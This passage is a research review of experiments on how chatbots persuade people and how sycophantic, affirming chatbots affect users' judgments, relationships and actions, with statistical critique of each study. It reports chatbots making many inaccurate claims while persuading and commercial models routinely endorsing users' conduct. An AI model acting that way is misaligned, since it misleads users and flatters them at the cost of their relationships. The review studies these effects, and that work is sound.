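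Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models, strategies and other features, which let them estimate what made the chatbots more persuasive. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points on average, Grok-3 by 9.1 and the smallest model by 1.2.

| Change to the chatbot | Points of extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
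| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to rely on facts, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it wrong. When told to rely on facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

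The experiments have two unusual strengths. All three included the August version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points, so the method gives consistent results as long as the model stays the same. The researchers also used 707 political statements, which largely meets Brunswik's demand for a sample of situations. But they drew the statements from opinion-poll topics and GPT-4o's suggestions rather than from what people actually discuss with chatbots.

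Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after the first experiment. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and responded again, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one set of conversations and from 9.0 to 3.8 in another, so around 40% of it remained.

### Talking compared with reading

To test whether a written message could replace a live chat, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument from the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was about 50% more persuasive for both models tested. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6 (2.6 to 4.7).

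A month later the advantage had almost disappeared, with a remaining effect of 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message. The estimate for the message is quite uncertain (1.5 to 4.5), so conversation may still have had a modest lead. A study that measured opinions only on the day of the experiment would have been misleading about how much conversation adds.

The cause of the initial advantage is also unclear. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so those who talked also heard more arguments. To isolate the value of interaction, researchers could show each reader the full transcript of somebody else's conversation. Both groups would then see the same amount of material, but only those who talked could steer it.

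Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, reached a different conclusion in a preregistered study in Hebrew. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about policy in Israel, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. On the messaging app Telegram, one group of 50 discussed the questions with another person, and a second group discussed them with a bot built on GPT-4. The other two groups only read short paragraphs, written by a person or by the bot. Everyone knew whether their partner was human. All 200 then answered the questions again.

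| Partner | Answers changed after talking | Answers changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.6% | 21.2% |
| Bot | 19.2% | 18.4% |

The chats were more natural than those in most experiments. People used a familiar app, wrote as much as they liked and stopped when they felt they had covered the questions. Havin and Kleinman found no significant differences between the groups and concluded that reading a paragraph influenced people as much as talking to a partner.

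That conclusion is too strong for a study with 50 people per group. Each person gave five answers, so it is generous to treat all 250 answers in each group as independent. Even then, the 95% interval for talking to the bot compared with reading its paragraphs, calculated from the published percentages, runs from about 6 points fewer changed answers to 8 points more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, the researchers would have needed about 1,100 independent answers per group, more than four times as many as they had.

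The measure makes a difference even harder to detect. Any switch between yes and no counted as a change, and no control group answered twice without hearing a partner's views in between. Some people switch on a divisive question simply because they are unsure. If this explains half of the 18.4%, a conversation 50% more persuasive than a paragraph would add fewer than 5 points to the total, well within the interval. People did tend to change their answers more often when their partner disagreed, so at least part of the change was probably due to the partner's influence.

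The study makes it very unlikely that talking to the bot doubled the rate of change, and it shows that researchers can run such a comparison on an everyday messaging app. Its result is compatible with the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The conversations also differed, since the Telegram chats covered five questions and the British ones focused on a single statement.

### Live matching with human persuaders

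Havin and Kleinman's human partners were ordinary participants with no special reason to be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, offering the best human persuaders bonuses of up to £1,000. The persuaders stayed logged in during four-hour windows, and software randomly assigned each arriving participant to an AI or a human. Participants did not learn which they were talking to. This avoided a problem in Maier and colleagues' study, where many people didn't believe that their human adviser was human.

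The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, by 8.2 points over randomly chosen Prolific workers, 5.6 over the winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 over elite competitive debaters and 5.9 over professional fundraisers. In another experiment, on charitable donations, the outcome was a real decision.

Live matching has its own artificial features. Participants assigned to a human sometimes had to wait, and they were more likely than those assigned to the AI to never get a partner, although the researchers found no sign that this affected the AI's lead. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could borrow replies from another chatbot, whereas a real campaigner would probably have prepared text to paste in.

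One of the experiments may help explain why conversation beat the written message in the 2025 study. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its entire lead over debaters who had received extra coaching (difference 0.0, −1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that much of a chatbot's advantage in conversation comes from how much it can say. However, the restricted AI was both briefer and slower, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length from that of speed.

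In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who responded, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Paid to discuss an assigned issue

One objection to these persuasion experiments is that people rarely try to have their minds changed on an issue somebody else has picked, and the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 paper that it is unclear how far people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey, and that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in real life.

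Participants could stop after two rounds for the same pay, yet they continued for seven on average, which suggests that the conversations held their interest. But people who have accepted a paid task may also carry on out of conscientiousness, or because they worry that the researcher will reject careless work. Neither reason applies to a voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot while cooking dinner.

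The researchers also argue that the ranking of strategies will probably carry over even if the absolute effects don't, because earlier survey experiments gave similar results with paid online workers and with nationally representative samples. But that similarity doesn't address the objection, which is about why participants are listening rather than who they are. Facts may beat stories when people are willing to read for nine minutes, but stories could do better if the chatbot first has to get their attention.

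How much this matters depends on how the chatbot is used. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In that setting, a stranger's chatbot that raises a topic the voter did not choose and argues for one side is quite realistic. But the experiments leave out the many people who would never reply. If a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points among those who talk to it at length, but only one recipient in fifty does so, the average shift across all recipients is 0.2 points. The few who reply may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants.

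The mismatch with everyday use of ChatGPT or Claude lies more in the chatbot's instructions. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant about net zero has chosen the topic and wants an answer, and usually nobody has told the assistant to persuade her. The experiments show what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, but they cannot show how much it changes people's minds when they bring the question themselves.

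## Live conversations about participants' own problems

In Study 3 of Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a past conflict live with a chatbot. The other two experiments used vignettes but had the same main measures, so comparing the three gives some idea of how much a vignette result changes when the problem is real.

### Eight rounds about an old conflict

Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people through Prolific and showed them short examples of conflicts. In one, someone upsets their partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. In the others, someone tells a friend's crush about the friend's feelings, leaves a sibling off the guest list for a small party, or talks a lot about a new relationship to a friend who is going through a breakup. Only people who had experienced something "very similar" to at least one example could continue. This rule removed 881 recruits,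 and another 32 failed an attention check, which left 800.

The examples helped people remember a suitable conflict. They also steered people towards quarrels in which either side might have a case, so that opinions could change, and in which little was at stake, so that nobody had to relive something painful. The results therefore cover mild, debatable quarrels and may not apply to a divorce or a fight over an inheritance.

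Participants first wrote down their side of the story, then told it to the chatbot. The instructions invited them to ask questions, argue and demand a judgment, and they could take the conversation in any direction for eight rounds. Afterwards they wrote a short reflection on the chatbot and filled in the rating scales. The survey took about 20 minutes and paid $4.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to do the opposite. Both had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it. That last rule makes the results on repair easier to interpret, because the critical chatbot could not urge everyone to apologise. It also makes both chatbots less like ordinary assistants, which often offer practical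 suggestions unprompted.

To check that the affirming chatbot was realistic, the researchers gave the conversations from the experiment to commercial models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o without the special instructions. At each turn, the commercial model received the conversation so far and wrote the next reply. These replies endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming chatbot did, and far more often than the critical one. However, after the first exchange, the commercial models were continuing conversations that the experimental chatbots had partly written, so they may have kept to the stance those chatbots had already taken.

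The check also shows that none of the commercial models behaved like the critical chatbot. Study 3 therefore compares an affirming chatbot that is close to current products with a critical one that has few if any real counterparts. It cannot show how an affirming chatbot compares with a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

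### More certain of being right, less willing to make amends

The table gives the effects of talking to the affirming chatbot instead of the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Felt rightness | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
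| Likelihood of asking again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

People who had left someone out were about 0.7 points more willing to repair things than people who had meddled in someone else's business, a bigger difference than the one between the two chatbots on this outcome. Adjusting for the kind of conflict barely changed the chatbots' estimated effects.

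Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called both chatbots objective at the same rate, and takes this as a sign that users can't tell when a chatbot is too agreeable. The evidence is thin because few participants raised the subject. Cheng and colleagues counted how many people happened to mention objectivity or fairness in their written reflections, which was 7% with the affirming chatbot and 8% with the critical one.

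Warning people about sycophancy may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reused the screening, the affirming instructions and the eight-round chat with 2,610 people. All talked to the affirming chatbot, and some saw a banner above the chat. The strongest banner warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. It slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they rated it, but had no significant effect on how right they felt (*d* = −0.09, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.02) or on their willingness to repair.

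The title of that paper slightly overstates the evidence. Study 3's effect on felt rightness was about 0.6 standard deviations, calculated from its published interval, so a banner that reduced the effect by 0.2 would have removed a third of it. The interval only just includes a reduction that large. Still, the result fits Study 2b, where people rated a supposed AI adviser lower than a human one but followed its advice about as much.

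### About half the size of the vignette effects

The live effects were clearly smaller than those in the vignettes. To find out whether chance could explain the gaps, we can recover each study's standard error from its published interval, which is 3.92 standard errors wide. For felt rightness, Study 2a's estimate of 2.07 has a standard error of 0.163 and Study 3's estimate of 1.03 has one of 0.115. The studies used separate samples, so the standard error of the gap is:

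$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{0.163^2+0.115^2}=0.20$$

The gap is 2.07 − 1.03 = 1.04 points, and its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.43. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Comparison | Live effect as a share of the vignette effect | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt rightness, against Study 2a | 50% | 1.04 (0.65 to 1.43) |
| Felt rightness, against Study 2b | 66% | 0.52 (0.12 to 0.92) |
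| Willingness to repair, against Study 2a | 37% | 0.85 (0.44 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair, against Study 2b | 47% | 0.55 (0.13 to 0.97) |

No interval includes zero, so all four gaps are larger than chance would usually produce. But Cheng and colleagues planned to test the effect of sycophancy within each experiment. They did not preregister this comparison or randomly assign people to a vignette or a live chat. All four rows also rely on the same live study, so they are not independent confirmations.

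The published percentages imply that people who got an affirming reply rated their own rightness at a little over 5 on average in all three experiments. After criticism, the average was 3.3 in Study 2a and 3.6 in Study 2b, where people judged a stranger's quarrel. In the live study, where people discussed their own, it was just over 4, near the middle of the scale. The effect on felt rightness was therefore smaller in the live study almost entirely because ratings after criticism were higher. For willingness to repair, both groups' averages shifted toward each other in the live study.

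### Why realism may not explain the gap

The experiments differed in at least five ways at once, so they don't establish that people resist criticism of their own conduct and that vignettes miss this, though that may well be true.

| | Vignettes | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Whose problem | A stranger's | The participant's own |
| Opinion beforehand | None | Usually formed long before |
| The exchange | One ready-made reply | Eight rounds of chat |
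| The dilemmas | Four, in which a forum had blamed the poster | Hundreds, mild and ambiguous |
| The other person | A character in a paragraph | Someone the participant remembers |

The choice of dilemmas could produce the same pattern even if realism had no effect. In the vignettes, the critical reply had strong support because a whole forum had agreed with it and a human commenter had supplied the arguments. In the live study, the critical chatbot had to find fault with participants for choices such as keeping a party small, using only their own accounts of what happened. Such criticism might not persuade a stranger any more than it persuaded the participants.

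Because these conflicts were in the past, some people had presumably already apologised or lost touch with the other person. Their answers on the repair scale would hardly depend on the chatbot, which would shrink the average effect. Participants in the vignette studies, by contrast, faced a quarrel that was still open.

The effect of chatting instead of reading is uncertain too. Conversation was more persuasive than written messages in the political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which suggests that effects should be larger in the live study. But conversation had no clear advantage in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a trial of 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer and so faced the decision themselves. Their intention to take a stool test rose by about 13 or 14 points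 out of 100 whether they read a single AI message or talked to a chatbot, although the chatbot took three minutes longer.

### A design that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the two most important differences by crossing them. Half the participants would deal with their own problem and half with a supplied one. Within each half, some would read a single reply and others would chat. Cheng and colleagues have tested only two of these four combinations, shown here with their effects on how strongly participants felt they were in the right.

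| | Read one reply | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied problem | 2.07 and 1.55 | Not measured |
| Own problem | Not measured | 1.03 |

Let $\Delta$ be the effect of affirmation, compared with criticism, in one cell. The gap between the two measured cells is then the sum of two steps:

$$\Delta_{\text{own, chat}}-\Delta_{\text{supplied, read}}=\left(\Delta_{\text{own, chat}}-\Delta_{\text{supplied, chat}}\right)+\left(\Delta_{\text{supplied, chat}}-\Delta_{\text{supplied, read}}\right)$$

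The first bracket is the change in the effect when the problem is one's own, and the second is the change when people chat instead of reading. With Study 2a as the vignette result, the two must add up to −1.04, but many combinations give that sum. If chatting makes no difference, having a problem of one's own reduces the effect by about one point. If chatting makes affirmation 50% more powerful, as in the political experiments, having a problem of one's own must reduce the effect by about two points. If chatting halves the effect, whether the problem is one's own makes no difference.

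The design would work best if everyone passed the same screening and wrote an account of a conflict. The researchers would then randomly assign people to continue with their own account or to receive someone else's, shared with the writer's permission and without names or identifying details. Both groups would cover the same conflicts, so the choice of conflicts could not explain a difference between them. In the reading condition, the writer and the stranger could read the same reply. Participants should also rate how right they feel (or how right the writer was) before they get any advice, so that the researchers can see whose ratings changed and in which direction.

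Each cell needs an affirming and a critical group, which makes eight groups. If ratings vary about as much as in the published studies, roughly 1,400 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between participants' own problems and supplied ones. Detecting a half-point change in that difference between reading and chatting would take about 5,500 participants. Including a neutral chatbot would add four groups.

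Even this design would not separate the effects of an earlier opinion, memories of the other person and a stake in the outcome. People with a problem of their own have all three, and researchers can't assign them separately. Researchers could at least compare people who started out undecided with people who started out sure.

### Current problems and a neutral chatbot

Study 3 used old conflicts and had no neutral condition. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) differ on both points. The researchers asked participants to describe a personal situation on which they were seeking advice. The situation did not have to match an example, and it could be a problem they were still facing.

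The comparison chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to agree with users even without instructions to do so, the researchers had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then used a second pass to remove any language that validated or affirmed the user. If people still read approval into the neutral replies, as Cheng and colleagues found, the comparison will understate the effect of affirmation.

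In Study 2, 391 people talked to one of the two chatbots and rated the support it gave. In Study 3, another 592 people first named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice. After the chat, they predicted how a conversation with that person about the same problem would go.

| What participants rated | Affirming compared with neutral (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of their strengths | 0.73 |
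| Understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Confidence and clarity about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Feeling they had talked the problem through enough | 0.26 |
| Expected effort to be understood by the person they had named | 0.18 |

The largest effects are on ratings of validation, and they mainly confirm that the chatbot followed its instructions to validate people. The last two rows are closer to measuring AI influence, because they concern what people expect from someone else or feel they still need to discuss. Both effects are small, and the one on expected effort is also imprecise, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.34, calculated from the sample size. In a separate experiment, the same team found no sign that a single affirming conversation made people blame the other person more.

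These figures and Cheng and colleagues' 0.6 for felt rightness measure different outcomes, and a neutral comparator should normally give a smaller number than a critical one. Comparing them therefore does not show that current problems weaken AI influence.

In Study 5 by Ibrahim and colleagues, each of 500 participants discussed a problem for three turns with an affirming chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, labelled only as models A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants (roughly 50% to 59%), compared with the third expected from random picks. The order of the conversations made no detectable difference. People who picked the affirming chatbot were more likely to report that it had understood them best, but no more likely to report that it had given the most useful advice.

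This brings back an element of choice that random assignment removes. But three turns are probably enough for participants to feel understood and too few for them to find out whether the advice is any good. Study 5 also leaves open whether affirmation has a stronger effect on people who prefer it. This would be worth testing, because Shi and colleagues found that AI support beat human support only among people who had wanted it.

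### A different treatment for everyone

Unlike the sixteen vignette replies, the 800 conversations in Study 3 are not public, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to protect participants' privacy. Other researchers can ask for access. Without it, they have only the instructions given to the chatbots and some summary statistics, so they have to trust that the critical chatbot was not needlessly harsh.

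Besides giving different verdicts, the chatbots differed in how often they invited people to consider the other person's perspective. The affirming one did so in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may be how sycophancy reduces willingness to repair. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the focus separately from the verdict.

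The chatbot's responses also depend on how participants feel about their own problems. The affirming chatbot had to treat the user as not in the wrong, so it would support participants who arrived angry but contradict those who felt guilty and opened by admitting fault. Both responses are counted as affirmation in the analysis.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives some evidence that the difference between two chatbots can be smaller on some topics. People read conversations with a highly sycophantic chatbot or a much less sycophantic one and rated the chatbot's uncritical agreement from 1 to 5. The two chatbots' ratings were 1.97 points apart in conversations about moral questions but 1.53 apart in conversations about personal matters, mainly because the less sycophantic chatbot agreed more when the matter was personal. A second sample showed the same pattern. A quarrel with a friend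 is both moral and personal, so it is hard to tell how far this applies to Study 3. But if a chatbot instructed to be critical is milder when users talk about their own lives, that alone would reduce the effects measured in live conversations.

Researchers can limit the variation by changing only a small part of each exchange. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked participants to bring a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had caused difficult feelings. Before each suggestion, some participants saw a pane for five seconds in which the chatbot appeared to think about either being supportive or relying on expertise. The chatbot's instructions for writing the suggestions were the same in every group. Participants found the chatbot warmer with the supportive pane and more competent with the expert one. Researchers can't isolate an affirming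 verdict in the same way, because the chatbot expresses it throughout the conversation.

### How real the problems are

Cheng and colleagues write that Study 3 comes close to the way people use AI systems in the real world, and it does come closer than the vignettes. But the participants discussed a conflict because a survey had asked them to remember one, they had to keep to it for eight rounds, and they were paid for their time. Someone who types out a quarrel to a chatbot at midnight is usually still upset, may want to know what to write back, and can stop as soon as she has an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments were a little closer to real-world use because participants named something they wanted advice on, although they too might never have taken it to a chatbot without the study.

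*SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a way to study couples' conflicts as they happen. Couples first used an AI tool to discuss disagreements from a list they had drawn up, leaving out anything too sensitive. For the next four weeks, they could open the tool on their own devices whenever they felt a conflict starting, or handle the conflict in their usual way if it seemed too private. The researchers analysed only couples who had used the tool for three conflicts, once in each of its three modes. Studying conflicts as they happen is much closer to real life than asking couples to recall an old quarrel, but requiring three conflicts leaves out couples who argued less often and those who preferred to argue without a chatbot.

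## Effects over weeks and on real decisions

Most of the experiments described so far measured AI influence with rating scales, a few minutes after a single conversation. At that point the chatbot's arguments are fresh, nobody else has had a chance to dispute them, and participants lose nothing by giving a higher rating. In the British political experiments, only about 40% of the shift in opinion remained after a month. Ratings taken right after one conversation can also miss any effects that build up slowly in someone who consults a chatbot every few days.

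When people rate their intention to do something, they are only predicting their own behavior. In a Hungarian study of data donation, stated willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who actually donated. Researchers can get closer to real influence by following participants for longer or by measuring actions that require them to give something up, but few studies do both.

### Advice that people say they followed

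Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, waited two to three weeks before asking what people had done. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their own situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem within their topic with GPT-4o, with a filter blocking harmful advice. The ninth talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up survey.

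Across the eight advice groups, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the people who had chatted about hobbies.

The hobby group shows how little a "yes" to this question means by itself. A chat about gardening produces suggestions too, and someone who plants tomatoes every spring can truthfully report having followed a suggestion to plant tomatoes. Other people may remember the conversation only vaguely and say yes because it seems polite. All of this happens in the advice groups as well, so the researchers have to subtract it:

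$$75.6\%-59.5\%=16.1\text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval for this 16-point gap is 10 to 22 points. If discussing a personal problem makes nobody less likely to report following the chatbot's advice, then out of every 100 participants, about 60 would report following it whether they discussed a problem or hobbies, 16 would do so only after discussing a problem, and 24 would not in either case. So of the 76 who report following the advice after discussing a problem, only about one in five would have said no after talking about hobbies.

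Even the 16-point gap only approximates the share of people who acted because of the advice. The comparison group talked about hobbies, and suggestions about hobbies are probably easier and more pleasant to follow than advice to confront a manager, which would make the gap too small. But people who have just spent 20 minutes describing their insomnia may do something about it whatever the chatbot recommends, which would make the gap too large. A cleaner experiment would have everyone describe a problem, give advice to only half of them, and later ask all of them whether they had seen a doctor, applied for a job or had the difficult conversation. Participants would only have to report what they did, and the researchers could estimate the effect of the advice from the difference between the two halves.

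Within the advice groups, GPT-4o had access to the personal information of half the people who discussed a problem. Of these people, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others, a difference of about 4 points (0.2 to 8). Neither instructions to give more actionable advice nor instructions that stressed safety made a reliable difference.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked at whether people follow advice only on trivial matters. Among participants who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. People also followed more than 60% of the advice that a language model rated as high-stakes. But that was also true in the hobby group, so these percentages, too, are weak evidence about influence.

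AI advice initially lowered participants' well-being compared with the chat about hobbies, but Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference between the groups. If they had ended the study after the first session, they would have found a small harm without learning that it was temporary.

### Repeated conversations

A single conversation differs from regular use, even when the follow-up is long. Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared affirming and neutral chatbots in shorter experiments, also ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

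The table compares the affirming chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Difference with the affirming chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (*d* = −0.03) |
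| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (*d* = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (*d* = 0.01) |

The finding of lower social satisfaction is the most prominent because it is in the paper's title. The effect is small, about a fifth of a point, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the measure as exploratory, meaning they planned to look at it but not as a main test. The finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

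The data don't quite establish Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbot changed how people perceived their relationships but not how they behaved. They based this conclusion on the finding that people spent as much time with others as before. But if the four groups were equally large, the interval for time spent with others runs from a reduction of 0.18 standard deviations to an increase of 0.12, so that time may have fallen almost as much as people's satisfaction did.

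It is also unclear how much the three weeks added. People were more willing to ask the affirming chatbot for advice early on, and this difference persisted, so the study is better evidence that the effect lasts than that it grows. However, people did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the sessions, and this feeling grew faster with the affirming chatbot.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot gains more influence when it has information about the user. In this preregistered Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had an assigned relationship topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. One group's chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, a second group's had a summary of a long questionnaire each participant had filled in beforehand,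 and a third group's had no information about the participant.

How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation did somewhat affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

The finding on "repeated exposure" is weaker than it sounds, because everyone in the study talked to a chatbot for five days. The researchers randomly assigned people to types of personalisation, so they can attribute differences between those groups to the personalisation. A change shared by all three groups might come from the conversations, from answering the same questions every day, or from getting used to the study. Participants who missed a session also had to leave, and those who disliked the chatbot were presumably more likely to miss one. A group that answered the daily questions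 without any conversation would help to separate these explanations, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues' group with no chatbot is useful.

Akbulut and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations. With about 330 people per group, they would miss a difference of 0.20, like the one in social satisfaction, at least a quarter of the time. Long studies cost a lot per participant, so they tend to have less statistical power, even though the effects being tested are small. Even these studies are short compared with ordinary use. Some trials of ChatGPT have lasted four weeks, but many people have used chatbots for years.

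### Signing a petition with one's own name

The outcomes over weeks described so far are all self-reported. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, instead measured what people did. Their two preregistered experiments involved 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A leading AI model then tried to persuade the treatment group to sign, in a conversation averaging about seven minutes, while the control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

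People who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. This is a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign, because participants could say yes and then not finish the form.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
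|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed a charity donation to the organisation behind the petition instead of another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks on a tedious task that raised money (up to 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effects on signing were fairly consistent across petitions and as large as or larger than most effects in earlier experiments with other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The effect on the clicking task is less certain, since it was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The donations were also tiny, and the AI raised the average gift by 8 pence.

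The actions were real, but they demanded little of participants, who took them right after the conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the results extend to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. Timing also matters because persuasion can fade. A campaign that only needs a signature can collect it while the person is still persuaded, but influencing a vote three weeks later depends heavily on how much of the effect lasts.

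### Whether changed opinions predict changed actions

The same experiments provide the most direct test so far of whether studies of opinion can substitute for studies of action. In the first experiment, the researchers combined five AI models with three types of conversation to make 15 conditions. For each condition, they calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. If opinions are a good guide to action, the conditions that raised support most should also have produced the most signatures.

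Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found almost no relationship between chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. They concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

However, a correlation across 15 conditions has only 15 data points, no matter how many thousands of people contributed to them. A standard formula gives an approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ based on $n$ points:

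$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. Both intervals include 0.5, so the correlation could be strong enough to make studies of opinion a useful though imperfect guide to what moves people to act.

Random error in the estimates of each condition's effects on opinion and signing also pushes such a correlation towards zero. In addition, the strategies in the second experiment had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for the effects on opinion to predict.

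Another result is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms because it draws on thousands of participants instead of a handful of data points. The researchers randomly assigned some of the AI models to rely on information about the issue, the approach that works best for changing opinions. In the first experiment, this approach raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second experiment, it was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. This shows that at least one important feature of a chatbot can strengthen its effect on opinion without strengthening its effect on action.

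People's reports of how much they had learned fit the same pattern. Across the 15 conditions, average self-reported learning correlated at 0.87 (interval about 0.65 to 0.96) with the effect on support and at −0.15 (about −0.61 to 0.39) with the effect on signing. The intervals do not overlap, so the small number of conditions was enough to reveal a difference here.

A plausible explanation is the distinction political scientists draw between persuasion and mobilisation. Someone who opposes a petition may soften after hearing some facts and still refuse to sign, while someone who already agrees with it has little room to change her mind but may not have acted yet. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who had. One of the strategies that did well,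 getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, raised signing by 21.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

The chatbots changed both opinions and behaviour on average, and supporters remained the people most likely to respond, so opinions may still be relevant to behaviour. But a researcher who finds that one chatbot changes opinions more than another can't assume that it will also change behaviour more.

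### Persuaders and advisers

Maier and colleagues' donation experiment seems to point the other way, because neither AI nor human advice detectably changed how much of a £97 prize people gave to charity. Yet participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (*d* = 0.91). The AI also wrote about eight times as many words per conversation.

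The chatbots in the two studies had different instructions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues told theirs to get a signature. Maier and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 only that a user would ask for advice about splitting the money, and that it should stay on topic. They analyzed the transcripts and found that in 87% of conversations the AI affirmed what the user was inclined to do, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and that it never openly challenged anyone.

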